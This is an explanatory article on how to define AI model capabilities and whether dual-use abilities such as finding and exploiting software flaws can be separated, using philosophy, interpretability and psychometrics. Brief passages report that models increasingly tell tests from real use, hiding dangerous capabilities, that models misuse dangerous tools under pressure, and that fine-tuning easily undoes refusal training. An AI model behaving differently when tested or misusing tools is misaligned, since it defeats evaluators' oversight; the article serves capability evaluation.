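# When Are Two Capabilities of an AI Model the Same Capability?

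## What is a model capability?

A capability of an AI model is something the model can do, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in a program. Many capabilities are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for legitimate or harmful ends. Developers would like to offer the useful abilities and withhold the harmful ones, but whether they can depends partly on whether these are separate abilities. Computer security is the standard example. Defenders and attackers both find flaws in software, but defenders write patches to close them, while attackers write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a system or take control of it.

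Two statements from the AI company Anthropic seem to conflict. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that the same improvements made their model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a model that the company deliberately did not train on security tasks. That model nearly matches the stronger Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but falls far behind it at exploiting them. On a quick reading, the Mythos Preview statement suggests one skill with two uses, while the Opus 5 statement suggests separate skills that a developer can improve by different amounts. To tell which is right, we first need to know what a capability is, and then what would make two capabilities the same and what evidence could show it.

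### Some terms from machine learning

A large language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes which token is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change from one request to the next while the weights stay the same.

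Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing and code. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter and on narrower material. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 was trained on public and proprietary data, then fine-tuned towards values set out in Anthropic's written constitution. Fine-tuning can also affect what a model is able to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that gains in ability come increasingly from work done after the initial training.

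Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a model decline certain requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide further training of the original model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety classifier is a separate system that screens requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes some of them, without changing the main model's weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that send certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model.

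### The conditional analysis of model abilities

Few researchers who have thought about what a capability is accept the simplest definition, which equates it with a benchmark score. A model can miss a question because the wording was ambiguous or the scoring program misread the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. Under the more formal definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even after small rewordings.

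These definitions deal with luck and noise, but they still define a capability by what a model does under test. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin think this leaves something out, and in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* they borrow the missing part from an old theory of human ability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states the theory, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. A swimmer sitting in a library can swim, because she would swim if she got into the water and tried. In Harding and Sharadin's version for machines, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Most of their work goes into making that precise without assuming that a model has a will.

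They first define the model as its weights and architecture, and treat everything else as background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the method for picking each next token, and any filters around the model. The evaluator then has to define success at X by choosing a range of queries and a rule for judging the answers. For adding two-digit numbers, the queries are pairs of two-digit numbers and the rule is that the output equals their sum.

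Success is evidence of a capability only if it is reliable. A program that output random tokens would occasionally produce a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. A model can also fail at a task despite having the underlying competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker understands that other people can be mistaken. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still show this understanding in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions.

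Harding and Sharadin reject the view that a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X, which they take to be the working view among machine-learning practitioners. They object that success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 plus 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding the numbers. The same problem arises in real evaluations. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using three crude rules, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers built examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped.

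So Harding and Sharadin add the condition about trying. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the queries whenever that output is "best explained by its being directed at" X. The quoted phrase stands in for trying, and an evaluator can check for it by changing the input in two ways. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not. The model instructed to output 57 fails the check because it also gives 57 for 24 plus 34. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails too, because its answer may change when nothing relevant has. An output that passes the check but is wrong counts as a failed attempt.

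The check is easiest to apply to arithmetic. It is harder to apply to exploits, because two correct exploits for the same flaw may share almost no code. An evaluator therefore has to decide which differences between outputs matter before saying that the output has changed. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that for some abilities nearly any change to the input is relevant. They also acknowledge that evaluators cannot use behavioural tests to distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and may then have to examine the model's internal computation.

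Their account requires the evaluator to run many queries under several sets of background conditions, discard every output that was not an attempt at X, and measure the success rate among the rest. High reliability under one set of conditions is enough to establish the capability. Establishing that a model lacks the capability is much harder, because the evaluator would have to show that no set of conditions works, and nobody can try them all. If only a handful of attempts remain after the discarding, the result is weak evidence either way. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

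### Knowledge, propensity and permission

People often say that a model "can" or "cannot" turn a known flaw in a program into a working exploit when they mean something other than capability in this sense.

A model may be able to explain what sort of flaw a program has and why it is dangerous, yet still produce exploits that never run. Such a model has knowledge about exploitation without the capability. Philosophers disagree about how far the two can be separated in people. Their standard example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but still seems to know how to ski, and can teach it. Some reply that she keeps the ability in a sense, because she would succeed in some circumstances. The distinction is at least easy to test in a model, because evaluators can measure its knowledge by asking about exploits and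 its capability by running the ones it writes. A high score on the questions is weak evidence that the exploits will work.

Propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way: here, how readily it attempts an exploit when someone asks for one, or when someone has asked only for a patch. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and propensity in mathematical form. In a standard model from the theory of testing, the probability of success on a task is

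$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

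Now $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their example is a system that likes red and must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, it can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. Removing the upper limit gives the formula for capability again. In their experiments on six model families, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

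A propensity can also change a great deal while the weights stay the same. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures what models would do if they had dangerous tools. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had low propensities to misuse such tools in standard tests (2.2% and 7.8%), but models with scores this low reached as much as 59.3% under pressure. The study also found that general capability was largely independent of safety propensity, so a developer cannot reliably infer one from the other. The European Union's code of practice for AI now requires providers to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

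Permission, finally, is what the developer lets a given user do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. If the weights are sufficient for writing exploits, they are sufficient in both products, but Mythos 5 customers get the exploits while Fable 5 customers are handed over to a weaker model. Permissions can also separate closely related tasks. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 states that its safeguards allow searching for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but block searching for them in compiled programs, because attackers more commonly do the latter. This distinction is based on users' likely purposes, so it is not evidence that the model has separate abilities for source code and compiled programs.

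Harding and Sharadin consider a filter that catches every harmful output. They conclude that the model together with its filter would lack the ability to produce such outputs, but the model itself would keep it. They compare this to a fragile vase in thick bubble wrap, which nobody can break as things stand, though people still have the general ability to break vases. The ability of the whole system may be what matters to a customer of a well-guarded service, but the model's own ability is what matters to anyone worried about theft of the weights.

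### Why a model that refuses may still be capable

A refusal is an output but not an attempt at the task. Under the conditional analysis, an evaluator who asks for an exploit and receives a refusal should therefore discard the result when assessing capability, because it is evidence about propensity and does not show whether the model would have succeeded if it had tried.

Harding and Sharadin also argue that refusal training leaves a model's abilities mostly intact. After this training, a model produces hate speech far less often, but if it tried, it would do as well as before. They point out that refusal training changes the weights much less than earlier training did, that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, and that a little further fine-tuning easily undoes the effect, even when nobody intends it to. Their evidence dates from 2023 and earlier,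 so it does not establish that the same is true of every later training method. Still, the evidence from fine-tuning is the strongest, because it is hard to see how brief training could restore an ability so easily if refusal training had destroyed it.

Suppose, however, that refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so the conditional analysis appears to imply that it still has the ability. Yet most people would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Philosophers have raised the same problem about people who would succeed at something if they tried, but who are unable to try.

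Harding and Sharadin doubt that the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case, because their notion of trying is so thin. If it does have one, they can amend the analysis to say that a model is able to do X if some action is practically available to it and, if it tried that action, it would typically do X. For a model that only produces text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. A perfect refuser has no such action available, so it lacks the ability.

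This gives the expected answer for the perfect refuser, but it makes capability depend on propensity again, because refusal training lowers the likelihood of an attempt. A model that makes an attempt once in a million runs then falls somewhere between having the capability and lacking it. Harding and Sharadin mention a more practical measure in passing. On their account, fine-tuning strictly produces a new model, but if a model needs very little of it to succeed at X, that is indirect evidence that the original model could already do X. The amount of computation required might indicate how hard the ability was to elicit. By this measure, a model that never writes an exploit under any prompt, but writes good ones after a little extra training, has had its capability suppressed. If it needs about as much training as a model that never had the capability, there is a much better case that the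 capability is gone.

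## What could make two capabilities the same one?

If a model can both find flaws in programs and exploit them, the conditional analysis does not determine whether these are one capability or two. Psychologists, neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers have all had to count abilities or algorithms, and between them they use four standards. These standards conflict often enough that two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about how many abilities it has.

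### Four standards of sameness

The simplest standard is behaviour. Two capabilities are the same if they are abilities to succeed at the same tasks under the same conditions. Anyone who compares models only by their benchmark scores relies on this standard. Computer scientists apply a strict version to programs, which are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If a magnet is anything that attracts iron and points north, then lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets are one kind of thing, regardless of how they became magnetic.

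Psychologists who measure abilities usually want a criterion less tied to particular tasks, so they posit a latent trait, a quantity not directly observable that would explain how well people do on many tests, like the $\theta$ in the formula for capability above. Two tests measure the same ability if one trait explains the scores on both. Psychologists commonly check this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores.

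This standard can count two capabilities as the same even when the behaviour differs. In the stop-signal task, a person has to hold back a key press when a signal appears. In the Simon task, the person may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. The stimuli and actions differ, but researchers routinely treat both tasks as measures of "response inhibition", the ability to intercept an action that is already under way. Francken and colleagues note that this is disputable, because one could also describe the Simon task as a test of decision making.

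Neuroscientists, and the interpretability researchers who study the insides of AI models, tend to look for mechanisms. By their standard, two capabilities are the same if the same kinds of parts, organised in the same way, produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes a school of philosophy built on the observation that many scientists organise their work around finding mechanisms.

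Mechanism and behaviour come apart in the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic problems correctly by watching for small, unconscious movements of the questioner's head. Neural networks supply a more exact example. Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to do it with 59 numbers in place of 12, and concluded that the networks had learned different algorithms. Both algorithms place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. The "Clock" algorithm adds the two angles. The "Pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and works from there. The scores that they give to a candidate answer $c$ are

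$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Both are highest when $c$ is the right answer. But if $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so the extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero and all the candidates get nearly the same score. Networks compensate by using several circles at once, with different values of $w$. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of their networks, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%.

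Counting capabilities by mechanism can also give a different number from counting them by latent trait. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), a study of five language models, reports that the circuits (sets of connected components that carry out a task) behind simple arithmetic are largely distinct from those behind some linguistic tasks. Scores on the two kinds of task might still rise and fall together across models, because larger models do better at most things. A psychometrician would then have grounds for positing one trait where an interpretability researcher finds two mechanisms. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, argues for limits on an inference neuroscientists often make, that a category must be split in two when separate mechanisms underlie it.

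Under the independent control standard, two capabilities are the same if no intervention changes one without changing the other. This standard is the closest to what a developer wants to know. It comes from interventionist accounts of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Finding that a single latent trait accounts for two capabilities does not show that they meet this standard. People with a strong left leg tend to have a strong right leg, so a single trait would account for both measurements, but six weeks with one leg in a plaster cast will weaken that leg and not the other.

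Mechanism is not a sure guide either. A car's headlights and radio work by different mechanisms, and a mechanic can disable one and leave the other working, but a thief who can only take the battery will disable both. Whether two things can be controlled independently depends on which interventions are available.

Two systems may also behave alike until somebody intervenes. The Pizza and Clock networks had learned the same task, but when Zhong and colleagues cut each network's number representations down to a single circle, the Pizza network failed completely on pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The intervention therefore separated the Pizza network's ability to add some pairs from its ability to add others, but did not divide the Clock network's ability in this way.

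### The problem of grain

All these standards compare descriptions, and people can describe the same thing in more or less detail. Anyone free to choose the descriptions can therefore make any two capabilities the same or different. For example, writing exploits for two programs counts as different tasks if the description names the program, but writing an exploit and writing a patch count as the same task if the description is "reasoning about code".

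Computer scientists faced this problem when they tried to define an algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes, one where no two programs are really the same and one where all programs that perform the same operation are. Neither matches ordinary usage, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition between them will either. One example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, so 21 and 6 give 3 in one step. Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly, going from 21 to 15 to 9 to 3. It is slower, but a child who has not learned division can use it. Most mathematicians still call both versions Euclid's algorithm.

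Looking inside a brain or a model does not remove the difficulty. No two instances of a biological mechanism match cell for cell, so a scientist who groups them together has already decided to ignore some differences. Francken and colleagues describe a circle. Researchers test whether two tasks measure the same capacity by checking whether the tasks engage the same mechanism. But to judge whether two mechanisms are the same, they need to know which differences matter, and that depends on which capacity they want the mechanisms to explain. Francken and colleagues do not think the circle is vicious, because researchers can revise their tasks, concepts and mechanisms in turn.

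Later work on the Clock and the Pizza shows how easily a disagreement about how much detail to describe can be mistaken for a disagreement about facts, and the reverse. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treated both as versions of one abstract procedure, in which neurons pick out several overlapping groups of numbers that each contain the answer, and the network combines these groups to single it out. They compared the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. This coarser description is compatible with the claim that the networks differ in their details.

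Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenged that claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one Clock and one Pizza, and found the same disc-shaped arrangement of inputs inside both, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They concluded that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. This conclusion conflicts with the original account at every choice of grain. If the later account is right, something other than a difference in algorithm must explain why the two networks responded so differently when researchers cut them down to one circle.

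Something similar happens with ordinary addition in large language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a version of the Clock method. Other researchers describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to their own pattern, such as an answer within a certain range. These accounts may conflict, or they may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

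A related problem is deciding where a mechanism stops. Francken and colleagues call this the boundary problem, and ask whether the power supply of an electromagnet is part of the magnet. The problem matters for a model that can add in one format but not in another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 13 models on the same sums written in digits and in words. The median model got 87.4% right in digits, 36.4% in English words and 6.8% in Italian words. The units that mattered most for digits were mostly different from those that mattered most for English words (the overlap was 0.145, where 1 would mean identical sets). The paper concludes that when the circuit does not carry over to a new format, the ability does not either.

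Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing three Llama models on arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. All three formats shared a small set of neurons. When a model failed in one format, copying those neurons' activations from a success in another corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

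The formats differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but the two teams also differed in what they treated as part of adding. Naganna and colleagues looked for neurons only in the later layers, at the point where the model gives its answer, and only on problems it had solved. de Varda and colleagues searched all the layers and included wrong answers. A model could have several ways of reading a sum but only one way of adding the numbers once it has worked out what they are. It has several abilities to add if reading the sum is part of adding, and one if it is not.

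### Can the purpose of a classification fix its grain?

A natural reply is that our purpose in classifying things determines which differences matter. Blass and colleagues make this case for algorithms. Two programs that differ only in memory use may count as the same for somebody programming a full-size computer but as different for somebody programming a phone. They think any worthwhile notion of sameness will suit some purposes and not others. Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues, in *Capabilities*, go further and make purpose part of what a capability is. A thing has countless dispositions, and its capabilities are those that somebody has an interest in seeing exercised, such as a screwdriver's disposition to open paint cans.

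The reply helps considerably with the dispute about harmful abilities. A developer who wants to offer patches and withhold exploits cares about a difference between the two abilities if someone could use it to remove one and keep the other. Independent control therefore suits the developer's purpose better than the other three standards. The purpose also determines roughly how finely to divide abilities, since the developer doesn't need to distinguish exploits for one program from exploits for another unless it wants to permit some of them.

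But a purpose leaves some room for choice, which people with a stake in the answer can exploit. Blass and colleagues observe that the inventor of an algorithm is more likely than someone who later modifies it to say that the two versions are the same. A company that wants to release a model has a similar motive to describe the model's abilities coarsely when arguing that nobody could remove the harmful part, and finely when announcing that it has removed that part. Its critics have the opposite motives. The best protection is to state, before anyone runs the experiment, how finely capabilities will be divided.

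Even after one person has fixed one purpose, a yes-or-no relation of sameness works poorly for chains of small changes. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, begins by choosing an element to divide the list around. Some versions use the median of three elements, and few people would call it a new algorithm if the three became five. But if the number keeps growing, the program eventually has to find the median of the whole list, which is nearly as hard as sorting it, and most people would say that this is no longer quicksort. One could build a similar chain of tasks from explaining a flaw to exploiting it, with each task barely different from its neighbours. Because of such chains, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same title as that of Blass and colleagues, proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer.

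Whether two capabilities are the same is partly a matter of convention. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, holds that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into decisions about when two mechanisms are of the same type. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls "natural kind" an honorific for groupings that people discover in the world, as opposed to arbitrary ones, and capabilities may never qualify. Still, people choose only the measurements, the level of detail and the interventions that count, not the results. If deleting certain weights halves a model's score for exploits and lowers its patching score by 2 points, adopting a different convention will not change the size of either drop.

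### Identical, entangled, separable and prerequisite abilities

Once someone has fixed a model, a way of measuring each ability and a kind of intervention, four relations are worth distinguishing:

- Two capabilities are identical if they are two descriptions of one ability, so that no intervention of the stated kind changes one without the other.
- They are entangled if they are distinct, but reducing one costs some of the other. This is a matter of degree.
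- They are separable if they are distinct, and someone can largely remove one, in such a way that it stays removed, at little cost to the other.
- One is a prerequisite of the other if the other needs it but it does not need the other in return.

Reading French is a prerequisite for translating it, but plenty of people read French well and translate it badly. De Varda and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. When a model did not engage its circuit for sums written in digits, it almost always got a sum written in words wrong. When it did engage the circuit, it was more likely to be right but could still fail for other reasons.

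When one capability is a prerequisite of another, the two may be separable in only one direction. If a model must find a flaw before it can exploit it, a developer may be able to remove exploitation and keep discovery, but cannot remove discovery and keep exploitation. Both of Anthropic's statements could then be true, because improvements in finding flaws would tend to improve exploitation as well, but a model could still be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. However, the statements describe different models, and other explanations would also fit them.

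### The trade-off curve

A curve can express how far two abilities are entangled. The formalisation is this reference's own, although published experiments in which researchers selectively damage models supply points for such curves. Let $H(M)$ be the harmful score of a model $M$ and $B(M)$ its benign score, and let $\mathcal{I}$ be a stated class of interventions, such as deleting up to 1% of the weights. Then

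$$T(x) = \min_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \{\, B(M) - B(i(M)) \;:\; H(M) - H(i(M)) \ge x \,\}.$$

$T(x)$ is the smallest loss of benign score among all interventions in the class that cut the harmful score by at least $x$ points. $T(x)$ never falls as $x$ grows, because any intervention that cuts the harmful score by at least 40 points also cuts it by at least 20. To exclude suppression, evaluators can measure the harmful score after a fixed amount of further training meant to restore the ability.

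The invented numbers below are for a model that starts with 80 points on both tests. Each entry is the smallest possible drop in the benign score.

| Harmful points removed | Identical | Entangled | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 28 | 2 |
| 80 | 80 | 55 | 4 |

On a graph, the identical pair forms a straight diagonal line, the entangled pair forms a curve that starts low and bends upwards, and the separable pair forms a line that stays close to the horizontal axis. In the entangled case, a developer could remove half of the harmful score and lose 10 points on the other capability, but would lose another 45 by removing the rest. Whether the developer should stop halfway depends on how much safer a model with half the harmful score would be.

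Real data would be harder to read, because two tests of one ability may differ in difficulty, which could change the diagonal's slope or bend it. A steep curve alone therefore can't distinguish identity from heavy entanglement. Identity would require every intervention in the class to move the two scores together in the same fixed relation. Testing for a prerequisite requires two curves, one for removing each ability. If finding flaws is a prerequisite for exploiting them, the curve for removing the ability to exploit flaws may be flat, but the curve for removing the ability to find them must be steep.

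The choice of the class of interventions matters as much as the choice of tests. Almost any two abilities will look identical if the only permitted intervention is to add random noise to all the weights, but almost any two will look separable if the class includes replacing the whole model with a stored list of correct answers to the benign test. The problem of grain remains, but researchers can now write down their choice of class and others can criticise it. A useful class for a developer would contain the changes it could make to a model and still want to sell it.

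### Why separability is easier to prove than inseparability

Researchers can try only some of the interventions in a large class, so the curve they find lies on or above the true one, leaving aside measurement error. A better method may lower the curve but cannot raise it.

A single intervention shows that two abilities are separable if it removes the harmful one, leaves the benign one nearly intact and lasts, even if fifty earlier attempts failed. Showing that they are inseparable requires ruling out every intervention in the class being considered. Failed attempts support inseparability, more strongly if the methods were varied and had worked on some other pair of abilities, but they prove it only if the class is small enough for researchers to try every member. For example, researchers could switch off each layer of a 32-layer model in turn and show that no single layer separates two abilities,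 but a different kind of intervention might still separate them.

Even the proof of separability has a weak point, because calling a removal lasting means claiming that no retraining of a stated kind and amount would bring the ability back. This too is a claim about many possible attempts, and someone may later find a more efficient way to restore the ability. As in any test of capability, the evaluator also has to rule out the possibility that the model is refusing to use an ability it still has.

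The two sides of a dispute therefore have to show different things. A developer can support a claim to have removed exploit-writing and kept patching by giving the model to outside testers. If another developer releases both abilities together because it says nobody could do this, a single counterexample would refute that claim.

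## Do capabilities that rise together across models have to be the same?

Published scores are the easiest evidence to collect about two capabilities, but nearly all benchmark scores rise together, including scores for abilities that nobody would confuse. So even if the models that are best at finding flaws in programs are also best at exploiting them, that alone doesn't show that finding and exploiting are one ability.

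Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, ranked models on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings two at a time. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category and not much lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks from different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks. The lowest was 0.42, between a set of common-sense language puzzles and a set of competition mathematics problems.

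Much of this correlation comes from scale. A larger model trained on more text usually predicts every kind of text better, so its French, chemistry and code improve together. Time has a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks. Companies add to the effect by working on many skills for each release, since their customers want them all.

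### How a general factor produces correlations

Psychologists met the same pattern in people long ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single quantity, general intelligence, to explain it. The simplest version of his idea is the one-factor model, which splits a score on test $j$ into two parts:

$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + \sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}\; s_j.$$

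Here $g$ is the general factor, which is the same for every test, and $s_j$ is a part specific to test $j$. The loading $\lambda_j$ sets how much the general factor matters. All the quantities have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, and $g$ and the specific parts are uncorrelated with each other. The correlation between two tests is then the average of $x_1x_2$. When we multiply this out, every term containing a specific part averages to zero, which leaves

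$$r_{12} = \lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

Two tests that each load 0.9 on the general factor correlate at 0.81, although they have no specific skill in common. The specific part makes up only 19% of the variance on each test, but a model's two scores can still differ considerably. The difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 0.6, compared with 1 for each score.

A correlation of 0.81 could also come from two imperfect tests of a single ability. Then $g$ is the ability and the specific parts are measurement error. Repeating each test helps distinguish specific skills from error, because only error changes from one run to the next.

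The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the general factor could arise because tests draw on overlapping sets of many small skills, in which case it might not be an ability at all. If there are 1,000 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and two tests each use 810 of them chosen at random, about 656 skills will be common to both tests. The correlation will be 656/810, which is again 0.81. The two abilities are heavily entangled, since damage to the common skills harms both. But each also uses about 154 skills that the other does not, and a developer who wanted to remove one ability could target those.

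### Partial correlation

If a general factor lifts every score, a better question is whether two tests are related beyond what the general factor explains. Partial correlation answers it. We predict each model's score on both tests from $g$, and then check whether the models that beat the prediction on one test also beat it on the other. The formula is

$$r_{12\cdot g} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1g}\,r_{2g}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1g}^2)(1-r_{2g}^2)}},$$

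where $r_{1g}$ and $r_{2g}$ are the correlations of the tests with $g$. In the example above both are 0.9, so the partial correlation is zero. If the two tests had correlated at 0.90 instead of 0.81, it would be 0.47, and something besides the general factor would connect them. If they had correlated at 0.75, it would be −0.32, and models that did unusually well on one would tend to do unusually badly on the other, even though the raw correlation was high.

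*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that one factor fitted the scores on a public leaderboard, but two demanding knowledge tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, remained correlated after accounting for that factor. The paper attributes this to both tests relying on accurate retrieval of facts. That is plausible, but a developer who bought training material for both tests would produce the same correlation.

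Researchers can't observe $g$ directly, so they estimate it from the same scores they want to explain, and this can produce misleading correlations. Krakauer removed the estimated general factor from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He read this as a sign of more specialised groups of abilities beneath the general one. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in his general factor, so removing it forces what is left of each model's five scores to add up to about zero. If some are above zero, others have to be below it, and with five tests this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4.

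Pairs with correlations far from −0.25 could still mean something. The remaining correlation was +0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and −0.80 between school arithmetic and the same science test. However, when Krakauer analysed two successive periods separately, with eight models in the first and seven in the second, the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from +0.92 to +0.13.

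### What recent factor analyses found

Most recent studies find one dominant factor. In Krakauer's analysis it accounted for 90% of the variation in five benchmarks, or 77% after he removed the effect of release date. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models on ten benchmarks. In human test scores, the first factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

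Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, asked how much of such a factor is model size. He used 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he controlled for size, it fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and he concluded that it was largely a proxy for scale. His preferred model, which treats size as a cause of capability and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve, gave two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. The curve seems to explain most of the difference, because a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split. The number of factors an analyst finds can therefore depend on an assumption about how ability turns into scores.

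The answer can also depend on how many factors the analyst extracts. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight, and reports that extra parameters helped little with seven of them. High scores came mainly from a match between the training data, the model's design and the skill. The analysis used varimax rotation, which redraws the factors so that each test depends mostly on a few of them. This tends to break up a general factor even when there is one, so the paper's apparent conflict with the other studies may come from its method.

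All these studies share a weakness, which is that their models are not independent of one another. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, build each on the lessons of the last, and often aim at well-known benchmarks. If every company bought the same books on chemistry and on law, their models would improve at both subjects together even if the two skills were unrelated. Kearns had a large sample, but because of this overlap, adding models helps less than adding people would. Some studies also have few models. Krakauer's table lists 39, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, and his most recent period contained four.

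Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why capabilities rise together across models, both of which would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" explanation, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

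The analysis did find a weak second factor. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks with software tools and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Since Anthropic has concentrated on such tasks, Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight because the factor was only borderline statistically significant.

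### Finding and exploiting flaws in Claude models

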